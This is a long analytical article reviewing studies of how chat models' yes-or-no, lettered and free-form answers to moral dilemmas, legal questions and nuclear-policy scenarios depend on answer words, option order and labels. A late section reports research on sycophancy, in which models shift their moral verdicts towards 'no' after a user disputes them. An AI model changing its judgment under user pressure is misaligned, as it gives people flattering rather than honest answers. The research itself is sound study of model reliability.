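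## Yes-or-no questions and chat models

Researchers test whether a model prefers the word "yes" or "no" by reversing the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate runs into serious trouble. The question is either "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that answers "no" to both has advised the person to stay in the first case and to leave in the second.

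A preference for doing nothing can't produce that contradiction, because a model that always favoured staying would answer "no" when asked about leaving and "yes" when asked about staying.

### Measuring the lean

Suppose a model answers 100 such dilemmas in both wordings. On 60 of them, it gives one "yes" and one "no", so its advice is consistent. On 30 it answers "no" twice, and on 10 it answers "yes" twice. Each consistent dilemma adds one "no" to the total, each double "no" adds two, and each double "yes" adds none. In general,

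"no" share in one wording + "no" share in the other = 100% + ("no" to both − "yes" to both).

The difference in brackets is the model's *lean* towards "no". Here it is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the two "no" shares add up to 120%. The lean is also how many points support for an action changes by between the two wordings. A lean of zero can hide contradictory answers, just as an even split of flips can. The studies below report different figures, most of which can be converted to a lean.

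### People and four chat models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing, and nine set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1. They either gave advice or answered as if they were taking part in the experiment. In the moral dilemmas, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did, a separate finding from the answer-word preference.

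In their second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings but the choice stayed the same. Most of the models leaned towards "no", but people did not. The third study repeated the test with 491 participants and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. With a 33.7-point difference, a model with no overall preference between leaving and staying would recommend leaving about a third of the time in one wording and two thirds in the other.

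GPT-4o may be an exception to the tendency to answer "no". The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, covered GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 models, with 490 people in the second study. It lists GPT-4o as an exception, while the published abstract refers only to "most LLMs". On the Reddit conflicts, however, even the least affected of the four models shifted about twice as much as people did, so GPT-4o may not be an exception in everyday dilemmas.

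These experiments reverse only the question, so unlike Huang's, they can't separate the word from its printed place or the verdict behind it.

### Chat training as a possible source

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of the preference. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat version and with Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chat version showed a strong preference for "no" and for inaction. Centaur's developers started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so Cheung and colleagues probably compared models of that size.

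Comparing versions of one model removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons in other studies, such as which data the models were first trained on. Centaur's result suggests that further training doesn't have to create a preference for "no". But Centaur was trained to imitate people, who barely have this preference, so its result is weak evidence about other kinds of training.

A lack of firm views on the dilemmas is unlikely to explain why a base model seems neutral, because a constant pull has the most influence on an undecided model. The base model may instead have a small preference that chat training amplifies. In the gap-and-pull model, a base model with a gap of 0.4 and a pull of 0.2 would choose its favoured action with probability 0.65 in one wording and 0.55 in the other. If training multiplied all of its scores by five, the gap would be 2 and the pull 1, and the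 probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.73. The difference between the wordings would more than double, even though training had not favoured either word. Next-token probabilities from the base and chat versions could show whether training amplified an existing preference or created a new one.

The study covers one model family from one developer. In chat training, models learn to follow instructions, learn from people's ratings, and learn to avoid harmful answers, among other stages. This comparison doesn't show which stage matters. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. One reason may be that a rater who sees only one answer can't notice that it contradicts the answer to the reversed question.

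The result is therefore good evidence that chat training strengthened the preference in one Llama model, but weak evidence about chat models in general. It also suggests that preferences for answer words and for labels can have different causes, since base models in the survey experiments favoured "A" about as much as chat models did.

### Legal questions in five forms

If chat training produced a general preference for the word "no", the preference should also appear outside moral dilemmas. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five chat models on questions about legal texts. The study started from acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they believe. One common estimate of this tendency is about 10%.

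Seven of the nine tasks were in English, with about 3,400 questions in total. Models had to decide, for example, whether a contract clause capped a party's liability. In another task, they had to decide whether a sentence defined a term, and the main forms of that question were:

- **Neutral:** "What type of sentence is this?" (answer "Definition" or "Other")
- **Yes or no:** "Is the sentence defining a term?"
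- **Agree:** "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- **Disagree:** "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?"

A fifth form began with "Don't you agree", which Braun considers ambiguous. The models answered each question separately and with some randomness.

Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English "irrespective of their size", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. The main evidence is a comparison with the neutral form. In the "agree" form, the models answered "no" 29% to 187% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral form ("Other" in the definition task). In the "disagree" form, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they chose that neutral option.

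The comparison for the "disagree" form uses the wrong baseline. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" thinks that it is a definition, so the matching neutral answer is the first option. In the neutral form, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. It answered "no" to the "disagree" questions 1,390 times, which Braun counts as a 190% increase over 479. A consistent model would have answered "no" 2,915 times, so Llama's count was 52% too low. By this comparison, all five models answered "no" too few times, by 31% to 85%.

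Adding the "no" shares of the "agree" and "disagree" forms avoids the neutral baseline. For a consistent respondent, they should total 100%. The following sums do not appear in Braun's article but come from its published counts (rounded after adding):

| Model | "No" to "agree", English | "No" to "disagree", English | Sum, English | Sum, German | Sum, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 74% | 104% | 73% |
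| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 80% | 115% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 70% | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% | 100% | 68% |

By this test, four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English, by 20 to 30 points. Llama 3.3 70B must have answered "yes" to both forms on at least 30% of the questions. GPT-4o's sum is too close to 100% to indicate a lean, although it could still have given contradictory answers on many questions. Random answers can't explain the low sums, because a model answering at random would say "no" half the time in each form, for a sum of 100%.

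The open models show no improvement with size. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of them, has the lowest sum in all three languages. These models come from different families and releases, so the figures can't rule out an effect of size.

Careless reading may account for part of the lean. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 59% of the "disagree" questions. That share would have been 33% if the model had been consistent and 67% if it had treated "disagree" as "agree". Gemma 2 27B's share also falls between its two corresponding figures. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this explanation, because it answered "yes" to 92% of the "disagree" questions, when consistency would have produced 62% and misreading 38%. Mistral Small doesn't fit it either.

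Comparison with the neutral form suggests a different pattern. All five models chose the named category (such as "Definition") less often in both the "agree" and "disagree" forms than in the neutral form, whether rejecting it meant answering "yes" or "no". But the neutral form always listed the named category first, so a position preference could have raised its share there. The answer instructions also listed "yes" before "no", so a preference for the first answer could have contributed to the lean towards "yes". The direction of the result therefore depends on the baseline, and Braun's counts don't support a general preference for the word "no".

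### "Right", "wrong" and neither

More recent evidence on moral questions does show a consistent lean towards "no". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short stories in six languages and collected about 1.1 million replies. Most of the stories came from a published set with human ratings of how wrong each act is. The models answered oppositely worded questions, such as whether an act was "wrong" and whether it was "right", or whether they supported it and whether they opposed it. In English, the researchers also reversed the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions.

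With plain questions, all eight models favoured "no" in every language, including English. Huang and colleagues report half the difference between the two wordings, so doubling their figures gives the lean in points. Averaged over the six languages, it was about:

| Model | Lean towards "no" |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 |
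| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 |

The Claude models don't become steadily more balanced from the smallest product tier (Haiku) to the largest (Opus). Most of the parameter counts are unpublished, so the table provides little other evidence about size.

A double "no" is less clearly a contradiction here than in the roommate example. A sensible person might answer "no" to both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" about eating dessert before the main course, because the act has no moral importance. A person can also neither support nor oppose an act. Huang and colleagues found that the lean was largest on stories about acceptable acts, smaller on contested ones and smallest on clear violations, as we would expect if some of the double "no" answers meant "neither". If the lean came from a preference that mainly decided close calls, it should have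 been largest on the contested stories.

The lean also changed when the models chose between letters that stood for full statements, such as "I support what Elsa did" and "I oppose what Elsa did". They then favoured the statement that repeated the question's term, which was equivalent to answering "yes". A general reluctance to affirm what the question asks can't explain both results. A preference for the word "no" could explain the difference, but so could the lack of a "neither" option, since the models had to pick one of the two statements.

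Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked open and commercial models to judge value statements and the sentiment of texts as people would. The models gave more negative judgments when they had only two options than when they used a graded scale. They may prefer the negative answer, or they may require more than mild agreement before choosing the positive one. Mild agreement can be recorded on a graded scale, but with two options it must be counted as either positive or negative.

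For plain questions, the lean changed the overall level of approval more than the ranking of the stories. In a typical combination of model and language, scores from yes-or-no answers correlated at 0.92 with scores from free one-sentence answers. The average score for a story differed by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yes-or-no answers could therefore be used to find which acts a model judges more harshly, but they are less reliable for measuring the share of acts it approves of.

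Negative questions, like Braun's "Don't you agree" form, can also make "yes" and "no" ambiguous. When Huang and colleagues asked "Do you not agree with what X did?", some replies used "yes" to mean "I agree" and others used it to mean "I do not agree". Only 22% of usable replies to English questions of this type, which used "agree", "disagree", "support" or "oppose", used "yes" to affirm that term, compared with 99% for "Don't you think…?" questions. Across all languages, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Counting "no" answers to negative questions therefore reveals little about what a model favours unless the researcher also reads the rest of the sentence.

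### Smaller and larger chat models on the same dilemmas

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on size, because they tested smaller and larger chat models from the same families on the same moral dilemmas. They rewrote ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios in two versions, including the one about the injured deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, although its condition is the same in both.

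The results for four pairs of models, as percentages of the dilemmas, were:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
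| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

In all three open families, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often and favoured the same outcome more often. The lean towards "no" fell from 44 points to 6 in the Llama pair and from 54 to 25 in the Gemma pair. It fell only from 19 to 15 in the Qwen pair, because the larger model also answered "yes" to both versions less often. GPT-4o also did much better than GPT-4o mini, although OpenAI hasn't published the size of either.

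These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only 218 of 657 rewritten scenarios, the ones on which simulated philosophers with different moral theories disagreed. Eight models answered "no" to both versions an average of 30% of the time on the selected scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios.

"No" also meant inaction in both versions, unlike in the roommate example. A larger model could therefore do better because it has a weaker preference for the word "no", a weaker preference for inaction, or a firmer view about the deer. To separate the word from inaction, researchers could ask whether the driver will let the friend go ahead, so that "yes" means inaction.

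This overlap may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently in the two studies. On Braun's English legal questions, it leaned 26 points towards "yes", but here it leaned 44 points towards "no". The legal questions did not involve a choice between acting and doing nothing. The texts and wording also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. It does make a fixed preference for one answer word unlikely.

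Some models leaned toward "yes" instead on the same moral dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions of a dilemma 22.7% of the time and "no" to both 6.3% of the time. Grok 4.3 also answered "yes" to both slightly more often than "no" to both (14.7% versus 11.9%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both on 17.9% of dilemmas and "yes" to both on only 0.5%. Counting only double "no" answers would make Gemini look like one of the least biased of these models, even though it contradicted itself on 29% of the dilemmas.

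Lee and colleagues also asked eight models, including both sizes from each open family, to think step by step before answering. On average, the models then answered "no" to both versions of 14% of the dilemmas, down from 30%, but "yes" to both versions of 14%, up from 6%. Gemma 3 12B went from a 54-point lean towards "no" to a 14-point lean towards "yes". Llama 3.1 70B contradicted itself on 25% of the dilemmas, up from 16%. In another prompt, the researchers told the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the situation with the default reversed, and then answer again. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to both versions of 96% of the dilemmas.

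Even with step-by-step reasoning, the larger model in each open family contradicted itself less often than the smaller one, though the gap between the Gemma models was much smaller than without reasoning. Without reasoning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model contradicted itself on 56% of the dilemmas and the 27-billion-parameter model on 34%. With reasoning, the figures were 33% and 27%.

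## Ten frontier models with position, word and verdict separated

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were current in mid-2026, using the method from the first section, which separates an answer's position, its word and its verdict.

The models judged 20 dilemmas from psychological research, on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted suicide. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action based on weighing costs and benefits and one based on a moral rule. Most models ran with several amounts of reasoning, which gave 23 settings and about 1.35 million answers in total. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

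### Ratings as a measure of stance

To see how far a yes-or-no answer departs from a model's stance, a researcher needs a measure of stance that doesn't use yes or no. Huang asked how morally acceptable each course of action was, on a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. There were 24 versions of the question, which varied the scale, its direction, the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and the course of action. Each version went to the model in a fresh conversation. With all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1,

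stance θ = average rating of the cost-benefit course − average rating of the rule course.

If a model rates the two courses 0.7 and 0.4, θ is 0.3. Its values range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the model rates the two courses almost equally.

Ratings are not neutral, because format can affect them too, but they are steady enough to serve as a reference. Estimates of θ for the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the model and setting. By comparison, the dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points in every setting, and the largest yes-or-no effect was 0.91.

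### Splitting the yes-or-no effect

The next set of prompts asked whether the model approved of the cost-benefit course or opposed it, with the answer words in both orders. For either printed order, let

d = share of "yes" when the question says "approve" + share of "yes" when it says "oppose" − 1.

Here d is the lean from the previous section with its sign reversed, so a d of −0.91 is a lean of 91 points towards "no".

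A preference for the word "no" makes d negative in both printed orders. A preference for the last-printed answer makes d negative when "no" is last and positive when "yes" is last. The average and half the difference therefore separate them:

word part = ½ (d<sub>yes first</sub> + d<sub>no first</sub>)

position part = ½ (d<sub>yes first</sub> − d<sub>no first</sub>)

The two parts add up to d<sub>yes first</sub>, which is the apparent effect that a researcher would find by using only the usual order.

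For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the word part is −0.70 and the position part is −0.21, which gives an apparent effect of −0.91. The negative position part means the model favours the answer printed last. In the usual order that answer is "no", so the two preferences add together. When "no" comes first, they partly cancel, and the lean towards "no" falls to about half.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller-tier model, has an apparent effect of −0.74, made up of −0.40 for the word and −0.33 for position (the sum is off by 0.01 because of rounding). The two preferences are nearly equal, so they almost cancel when "no" is printed first, leaving a lean of about 7 points. Haiku would have looked nearly unbiased in a test that used only this order.

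The split for Sonnet 4.5 is uncertain because its replies often contained no readable "yes" or "no". Huang used only sets in which all four prompts had a usable answer, which left 43% of the planned sets. Most of the unreadable replies came from prompts that printed "no" first, and those prompts are needed to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

### Letters in place of yes and no

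The word part still includes any preference for a particular verdict, so Huang also used "A" and "B" as codes for yes and no. Each question had eight versions, covering every combination of three changes: swapping the letters' meanings, reversing the printed order, and asking about opposing instead of approving.

Across the eight versions, each letter and each position stands for "yes" as often as for "no". Verdict attachment is then the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones. The same answers also show how much the model prefers the letter A to B, regardless of what the letters stand for.

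The table shows results for each model at the lowest reasoning setting tested, which was still high for the two Gemini models. Positive numbers mean a preference for "yes", the first position, the affirmative verdict or the letter A.

| Model | Apparent effect | Word | Position | Verdict | Letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
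| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
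| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's many double "no" answers probably reflect a preference for the word itself rather than a verdict of "neither". A model that meant "neither" would also choose the letter for "no" both times, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't, and its verdict attachment is close to zero. However, only 11 dilemmas contributed to its letter results.

### A preference that the reversed question misses

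GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. On the plain questions it answered "yes" just under half the time, so its word part is near zero. When letters stood for the answers, it chose the letter that meant "yes" 71% of the time, regardless of which letter that was or whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". The preference also appeared with other labels, such as "1" and "2" or "+" and "−".

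A researcher who only reversed the questions would have rated Luna among the least biased of the ten models. Huang explains that "yes" carries the affirmative verdict in every version of a yes-or-no question, so reversing the question or the printed order can't separate a preference for the word from a preference for the verdict. A shift of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict and one of −0.45 towards the word "no" would add up to the observed −0.03.

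Other results from the same study make this cancellation doubtful. If Luna preferred negative words, the preference should also appear when the labels are words. With the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, its preference between them was only 0.02, and with "I do" and "I do not", it favoured "I do" by 0.29. These labels swapped meanings in half of the prompts, which may have confused the model. It's also possible that Luna has little verdict attachment when it answers in plain words, and that translating the answer into a code creates the attachment.

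The size of the effect also depends on how the question is reversed. In a further experiment, Huang asked about the other course of action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", as in the roommate example. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Its word part moved from −0.03 to −0.29, so Luna did lean towards "no" with this version of the question.

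Both figures fell by a similar amount, so the difference between them hardly changed. With either wording, replacing the answer words with letters raised Luna's share of affirmative answers by a little over 20 percentage points. This shift is the more dependable finding. It resembles the result for the right-or-wrong stories in the previous section, where letters also moved models from "no" towards the affirmative answer.

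### Product tiers and release dates

Huang concludes that "neither release date nor scale orders the profiles" of the models. The evidence on scale is indirect because the parameter counts are unpublished. Product tier is only a proxy for size, and a higher tier may also differ in training.

The table includes two pairs of Claude models from the same generation, and in neither does the larger tier do better overall. Sonnet 4.5 has a larger apparent effect than Haiku 4.5, and Opus 5 has a larger one than Sonnet 5. But the individual preferences don't all increase with tier. Sonnet 4.5 has a weaker position preference than Haiku 4.5 but a stronger preference for the word "no". Sonnet 5 has considerable verdict attachment, while Opus 5 has almost none.

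Letter preferences do not always weaken as models get larger. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 both clearly favoured "B", while the smaller model paired with each favoured it only slightly. When the labels were "1" and "2", Sonnet 4.5 still favoured the second label, by 0.23, but Opus 5 had no preference, so Opus 5 seems to have favoured the letter B itself.

Across successive Sonnet releases, the apparent effect moved from −0.91 in Sonnet 4.5 to −0.27 in Sonnet 4.6 and +0.07 in Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 also had the most verdict attachment of the three, and Opus 5, from the same generation, still leaned towards "no" by 32 points. Among the GPT models, verdict attachment was lowest in GPT-5.5 and highest in the later GPT-5.6 Luna.

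The sizes are known for two open models that Huang tested separately. Nemotron-3-Nano, with 30 billion parameters, had a verdict attachment of +0.26 with the labels A and B. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion, had a verdict attachment of +0.29 with Chinese labels. The two models are too close in size to reveal a trend, but the results show that verdict attachment isn't confined to the largest models.

In each of the 23 settings, at least one of the 12 measured preferences had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. With so many measurements, some intervals would exclude zero by chance. After correcting for this and ignoring effects below 0.05, Huang still found a preference in 20 settings. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort.

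The intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the 18 dilemmas were independent, but several are versions of the same story. This matters a good deal for the small effects but little for ones as large as Sonnet 4.5's.

### How firm answers hide a pull

The averages in the table depend on how many of the dilemmas are close calls for each model. To allow for this, Huang compared each model's binary answers with its ratings and fitted the formula

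probability of choosing the cost-benefit course = logistic((θ ± m) / s).

The sign is plus when the favoured word or place stands for the cost-benefit course and minus when it stands for the rule course. The pull, *m*, is on the same scale as the stance, so with an *m* of 0.1 the favoured answer wins even if the model's stance is up to 0.1 against it. Decisiveness, *s*, describes how sharply the answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other, and a smaller *s* means a more decisive model. In the gap-and-pull model used earlier, the gap is θ/s and the pull is m/s.

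These invented cases all have an *m* of 0.1:

| Stance θ | *s* | Probability with the favoured answer | Probability with the other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A decisive model can reverse its answer almost completely when the choice is close and show no effect when its preference is firm. An average effect near zero may therefore mean different things, and Huang gives an example of each.

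GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning appears to be *robust*. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as near a tie for this model, so a pull towards a word should have been visible. The fitted *m* is −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, so a pull as strong as Sonnet 4.6's (−0.11) is still possible. The apparent robustness also covers only the word and its position, since the model has a verdict attachment of +0.22.

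Gemini 3 Flash's firm answers may hide word and position preferences. Only three dilemmas were near a tie for it, too few to be conclusive. On those, the fit suggests a pull towards "no" (m/s = −1.2) and a weaker pull towards the first-printed answer (+0.4), which partly cancel in the usual order.

Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning is *unresolved*. Its apparent effect is only −0.04, but its *s* is 0.03, so its answers switch sides over a very narrow range of stances. For the word, m/s could be anywhere from −3.5 to +0.15. Settling it would take more dilemmas very close to this model's tie.

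Huang also tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, making predictions from the model's ratings before reading any of its yes-or-no answers. The formula predicted a word part of −0.44 and a position part of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position part better. The formula is useful for interpreting averages, but this test gives little reason to trust it on a single dilemma.

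### What reasoning changed

Huang ran eight of the models with different amounts of reasoning. For seven of them, the table compares no reasoning with the highest setting tested. (Sonnet 5 is missing because it did almost no reasoning even when the setting allowed it.)

| Model | Word | Position | Verdict | Letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.27 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.04 → −0.06 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
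| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 | −0.40 → −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 | −0.10 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 | −0.32 → +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | 0.00 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 | −0.08 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 | +0.06 → −0.01 |
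| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.07 | +0.42 → +0.22 | −0.12 → −0.04 |

With reasoning, the largest preferences shrank the most. Sonnet 4.5's apparent effect fell from −0.91 to −0.22, and its preference for the letter B almost disappeared. Haiku's apparent effect fell only from −0.74 to −0.42. Sonnet, the larger model, therefore leaned towards "no" more than Haiku without reasoning but less with it, so the ranking of the two Claude 4.5 tiers depends on how much the models reasoned.

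With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position preference nearly vanished, but its preference for "no" remained. Reasoning may not explain all of this change, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour was changing over time. Between June and August, with reasoning switched off and the same model name, a related measure of its order preference roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09. A measure of its yes-or-no effect stayed at −0.27.

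As on factual tests, reasoning tends to reduce these preferences but doesn't reliably remove them. In GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning created a preference. The apparent effect went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, nearly all of it towards the word "yes".

Luna's apparent effect stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three effort settings, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. The stable apparent effect is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't change Luna's plain yes-or-no answers, because Luna often gave them without reasoning. Even at high effort, it produced no reasoning for 62% of the yes-or-no prompts, compared with about 20% of the prompts with letters.

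Other models also reasoned less than their settings suggested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of its calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. An experiment that reports only the requested effort may therefore be comparing two settings in which the model reasoned nearly the same amount.

### Answers in the model's own words

Researchers can also avoid the problem by letting a model answer in its own words. Huang asked models to state what they would do, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, then classified each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, choosing the rule-based course or making no clear commitment.

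The models rarely avoided taking a side. In 97.5% of 23,035 replies, both classifiers found a commitment to the same course. The classifiers disagreed only about whether a model had committed itself at all. Reversing the order in which they saw the options never changed a committed verdict from one course to the other.

The free replies also agreed well with the ratings, with a correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 for a typical model and setting. The yes-or-no answers, averaged over both questions and both printed orders, typically agreed with the free replies equally well. That agreement was weakest, at 0.70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the setting with the strongest preference for "no".

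A high correlation shows that the methods rank a model's dilemmas similarly, but they could still differ in how much support they find for the cost-benefit course. The free-reply results also leave out Haiku 4.5, which had one of the largest yes-or-no effects. The story text never changed, so any effect of the order in which a story mentions the two courses would also be present in the free replies.

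The dilemmas come from published research, so they may have been in the models' training data. Also, 20 stories about extreme choices can't show how strong these preferences are in ordinary advice.

### User pressure and the word "no"

All these measurements come from single questions, and an answer-word preference can change during a conversation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied eleven models from the same three companies, including the newer GPT-6 Astra. After a model had judged a short moral story, a user either gave the opposite opinion or disputed the answer, and the model had to answer again. A control conversation left out the user's objection.

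In the yes-or-no version, the second question was either whether the action was "wrong" or whether it was "acceptable", and each wording appeared with the answer words in both orders. The bias measure is again *d*. Huang and Zhang averaged over the four versions, which cancels any constant preference for a word or position. They found that pressure from the user shifted answers towards "no". A model balanced on single questions may therefore lean towards "no" after a disagreement.

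The answer format also affected which models seemed most easily swayed, mainly when the user disputed the answer without offering an opinion. In that case, the average correlations between free replies, yes-or-no answers and lettered choices were only 0.30 to 0.63. When the user stated an opposing opinion, models ranked similarly across the three formats, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.93.

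Pressure, like option order, had the most effect on close calls. An opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's repeated answers to a story were divided than when they all agreed.

### Option order in nuclear decisions

A check on a different set of models found small order effects in some decisions and a large one in others. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. They shuffled the options every time and recorded the position of the chosen option. The letters followed the printed order, so the results don't separate position preferences from label preferences.

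Decisions about how far to escalate a conflict had five options, so each position would receive 20% of the answers if order didn't matter. The actual shares ranged from 16.5% to 22.7%. Decisions about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons showed an almost exactly even split between the two positions. But models chose not to seek weapons at least 99% of the time, and answers that consistent would look evenly split whatever the models' position preferences were.

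On arms control, by contrast, where the choice was whether to cooperate with an agreement, every model except Gemini chose the second option more often than the first. Llama 4 Maverick was the most uneven, choosing the second option 65.3% of the time. Because the two options were in random order, it was on average about 31 percentage points more likely to choose an option when that option came second.

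Jensen and colleagues say that the position results are "not a major cause for concern". That is reasonable for their overall comparisons, because they shuffled the options so that each had an equal chance of appearing in the favoured place. It is less reassuring for someone who asks Llama only once whether a state should cooperate, because the order of the options could affect the answer.

The near-even shares for escalation don't show how often answers flipped, either. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, but the options were reordered for each answer, so this figure mixes order effects with random variation. The released data include the option orders along with the answers, so others could estimate how much of the disagreement comes from order.

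## What averaging over option orders removes and what it hides

Shuffling the options, as in the nuclear study, keeps a position preference from favouring one answer across a whole test. Many researchers go further and ask each question in several orders, then combine the answers. The combined figure no longer depends on which option came first, but the model still has its position preference. A strong position preference can push the figure close to 50–50 even when the model favours one of the options.

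### How order averaging works

Zheng and colleagues take the probability that the model gave an option in each order, whatever letter it carried there, and calculate the mean:

averaged probability of an option = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>m</sub>) / m

Here m is the number of option orders, and so the number of queries per question. With two options, m is 2. With four options, it is 24 if every order is used, or 4 if only rotations are used. The choice of those four matters somewhat. Ok and colleagues found that about one in ten of the answers that were stable under the usual rotations flipped under another balanced set of four.

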